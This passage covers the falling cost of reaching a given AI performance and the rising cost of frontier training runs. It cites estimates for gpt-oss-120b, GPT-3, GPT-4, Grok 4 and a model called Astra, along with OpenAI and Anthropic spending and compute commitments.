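OpenAI provided a second example in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which is also more capable than the original GPT-4. OpenAI reported that training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. It probably also saved money by drawing on what it had learned from larger, more expensive models.

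New training methods explain part of the fall. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the post-training used for reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies by task, and the calculation excludes the experiments needed to develop the methods.

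The price of using AI has fallen too, probably for some of the same reasons as the cost of training it, including better chips and smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in math, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent every three months, or a factor of 13 a year.

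Meanwhile, the most expensive training runs have become more expensive. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, cites an estimate by Lambda, a cloud company, that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train. The $63 million figure for GPT-4 is about 14 times that, for nearly 70 times the compute. Computing got cheaper between the two models, but OpenAI used so much more of it that the total cost still rose.

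Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would bring it to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The rental cost has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year.

Epoch AI put the training cost of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around $500 million. Extending the two trends from GPT-4's release to that month gives about $310 million for the amortized cost and $660 million for the rental cost, so Grok 4's cost was roughly in line with the trends. It was much cheaper than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025.

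The best public cost figures for 2026 cover whole companies, but a rough estimate is possible for OpenAI's Astra, which was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Assuming the run lasted 95 days, like GPT-4's, and each GPU rented for $2 to $4 an hour, the GPUs would have cost at least $460 to $910 million.

OpenAI's accounts show that it spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The 2025 figure includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, probably mostly for computing. TechSpot reports that the operating loss grew from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, about 39 times the loss in the year OpenAI trained GPT-4.

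Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, or GPT-4's $63 million every 31 hours, though a large part presumably went to serving customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, a thousand times the estimated purchase price of the computer that trained GPT-4.
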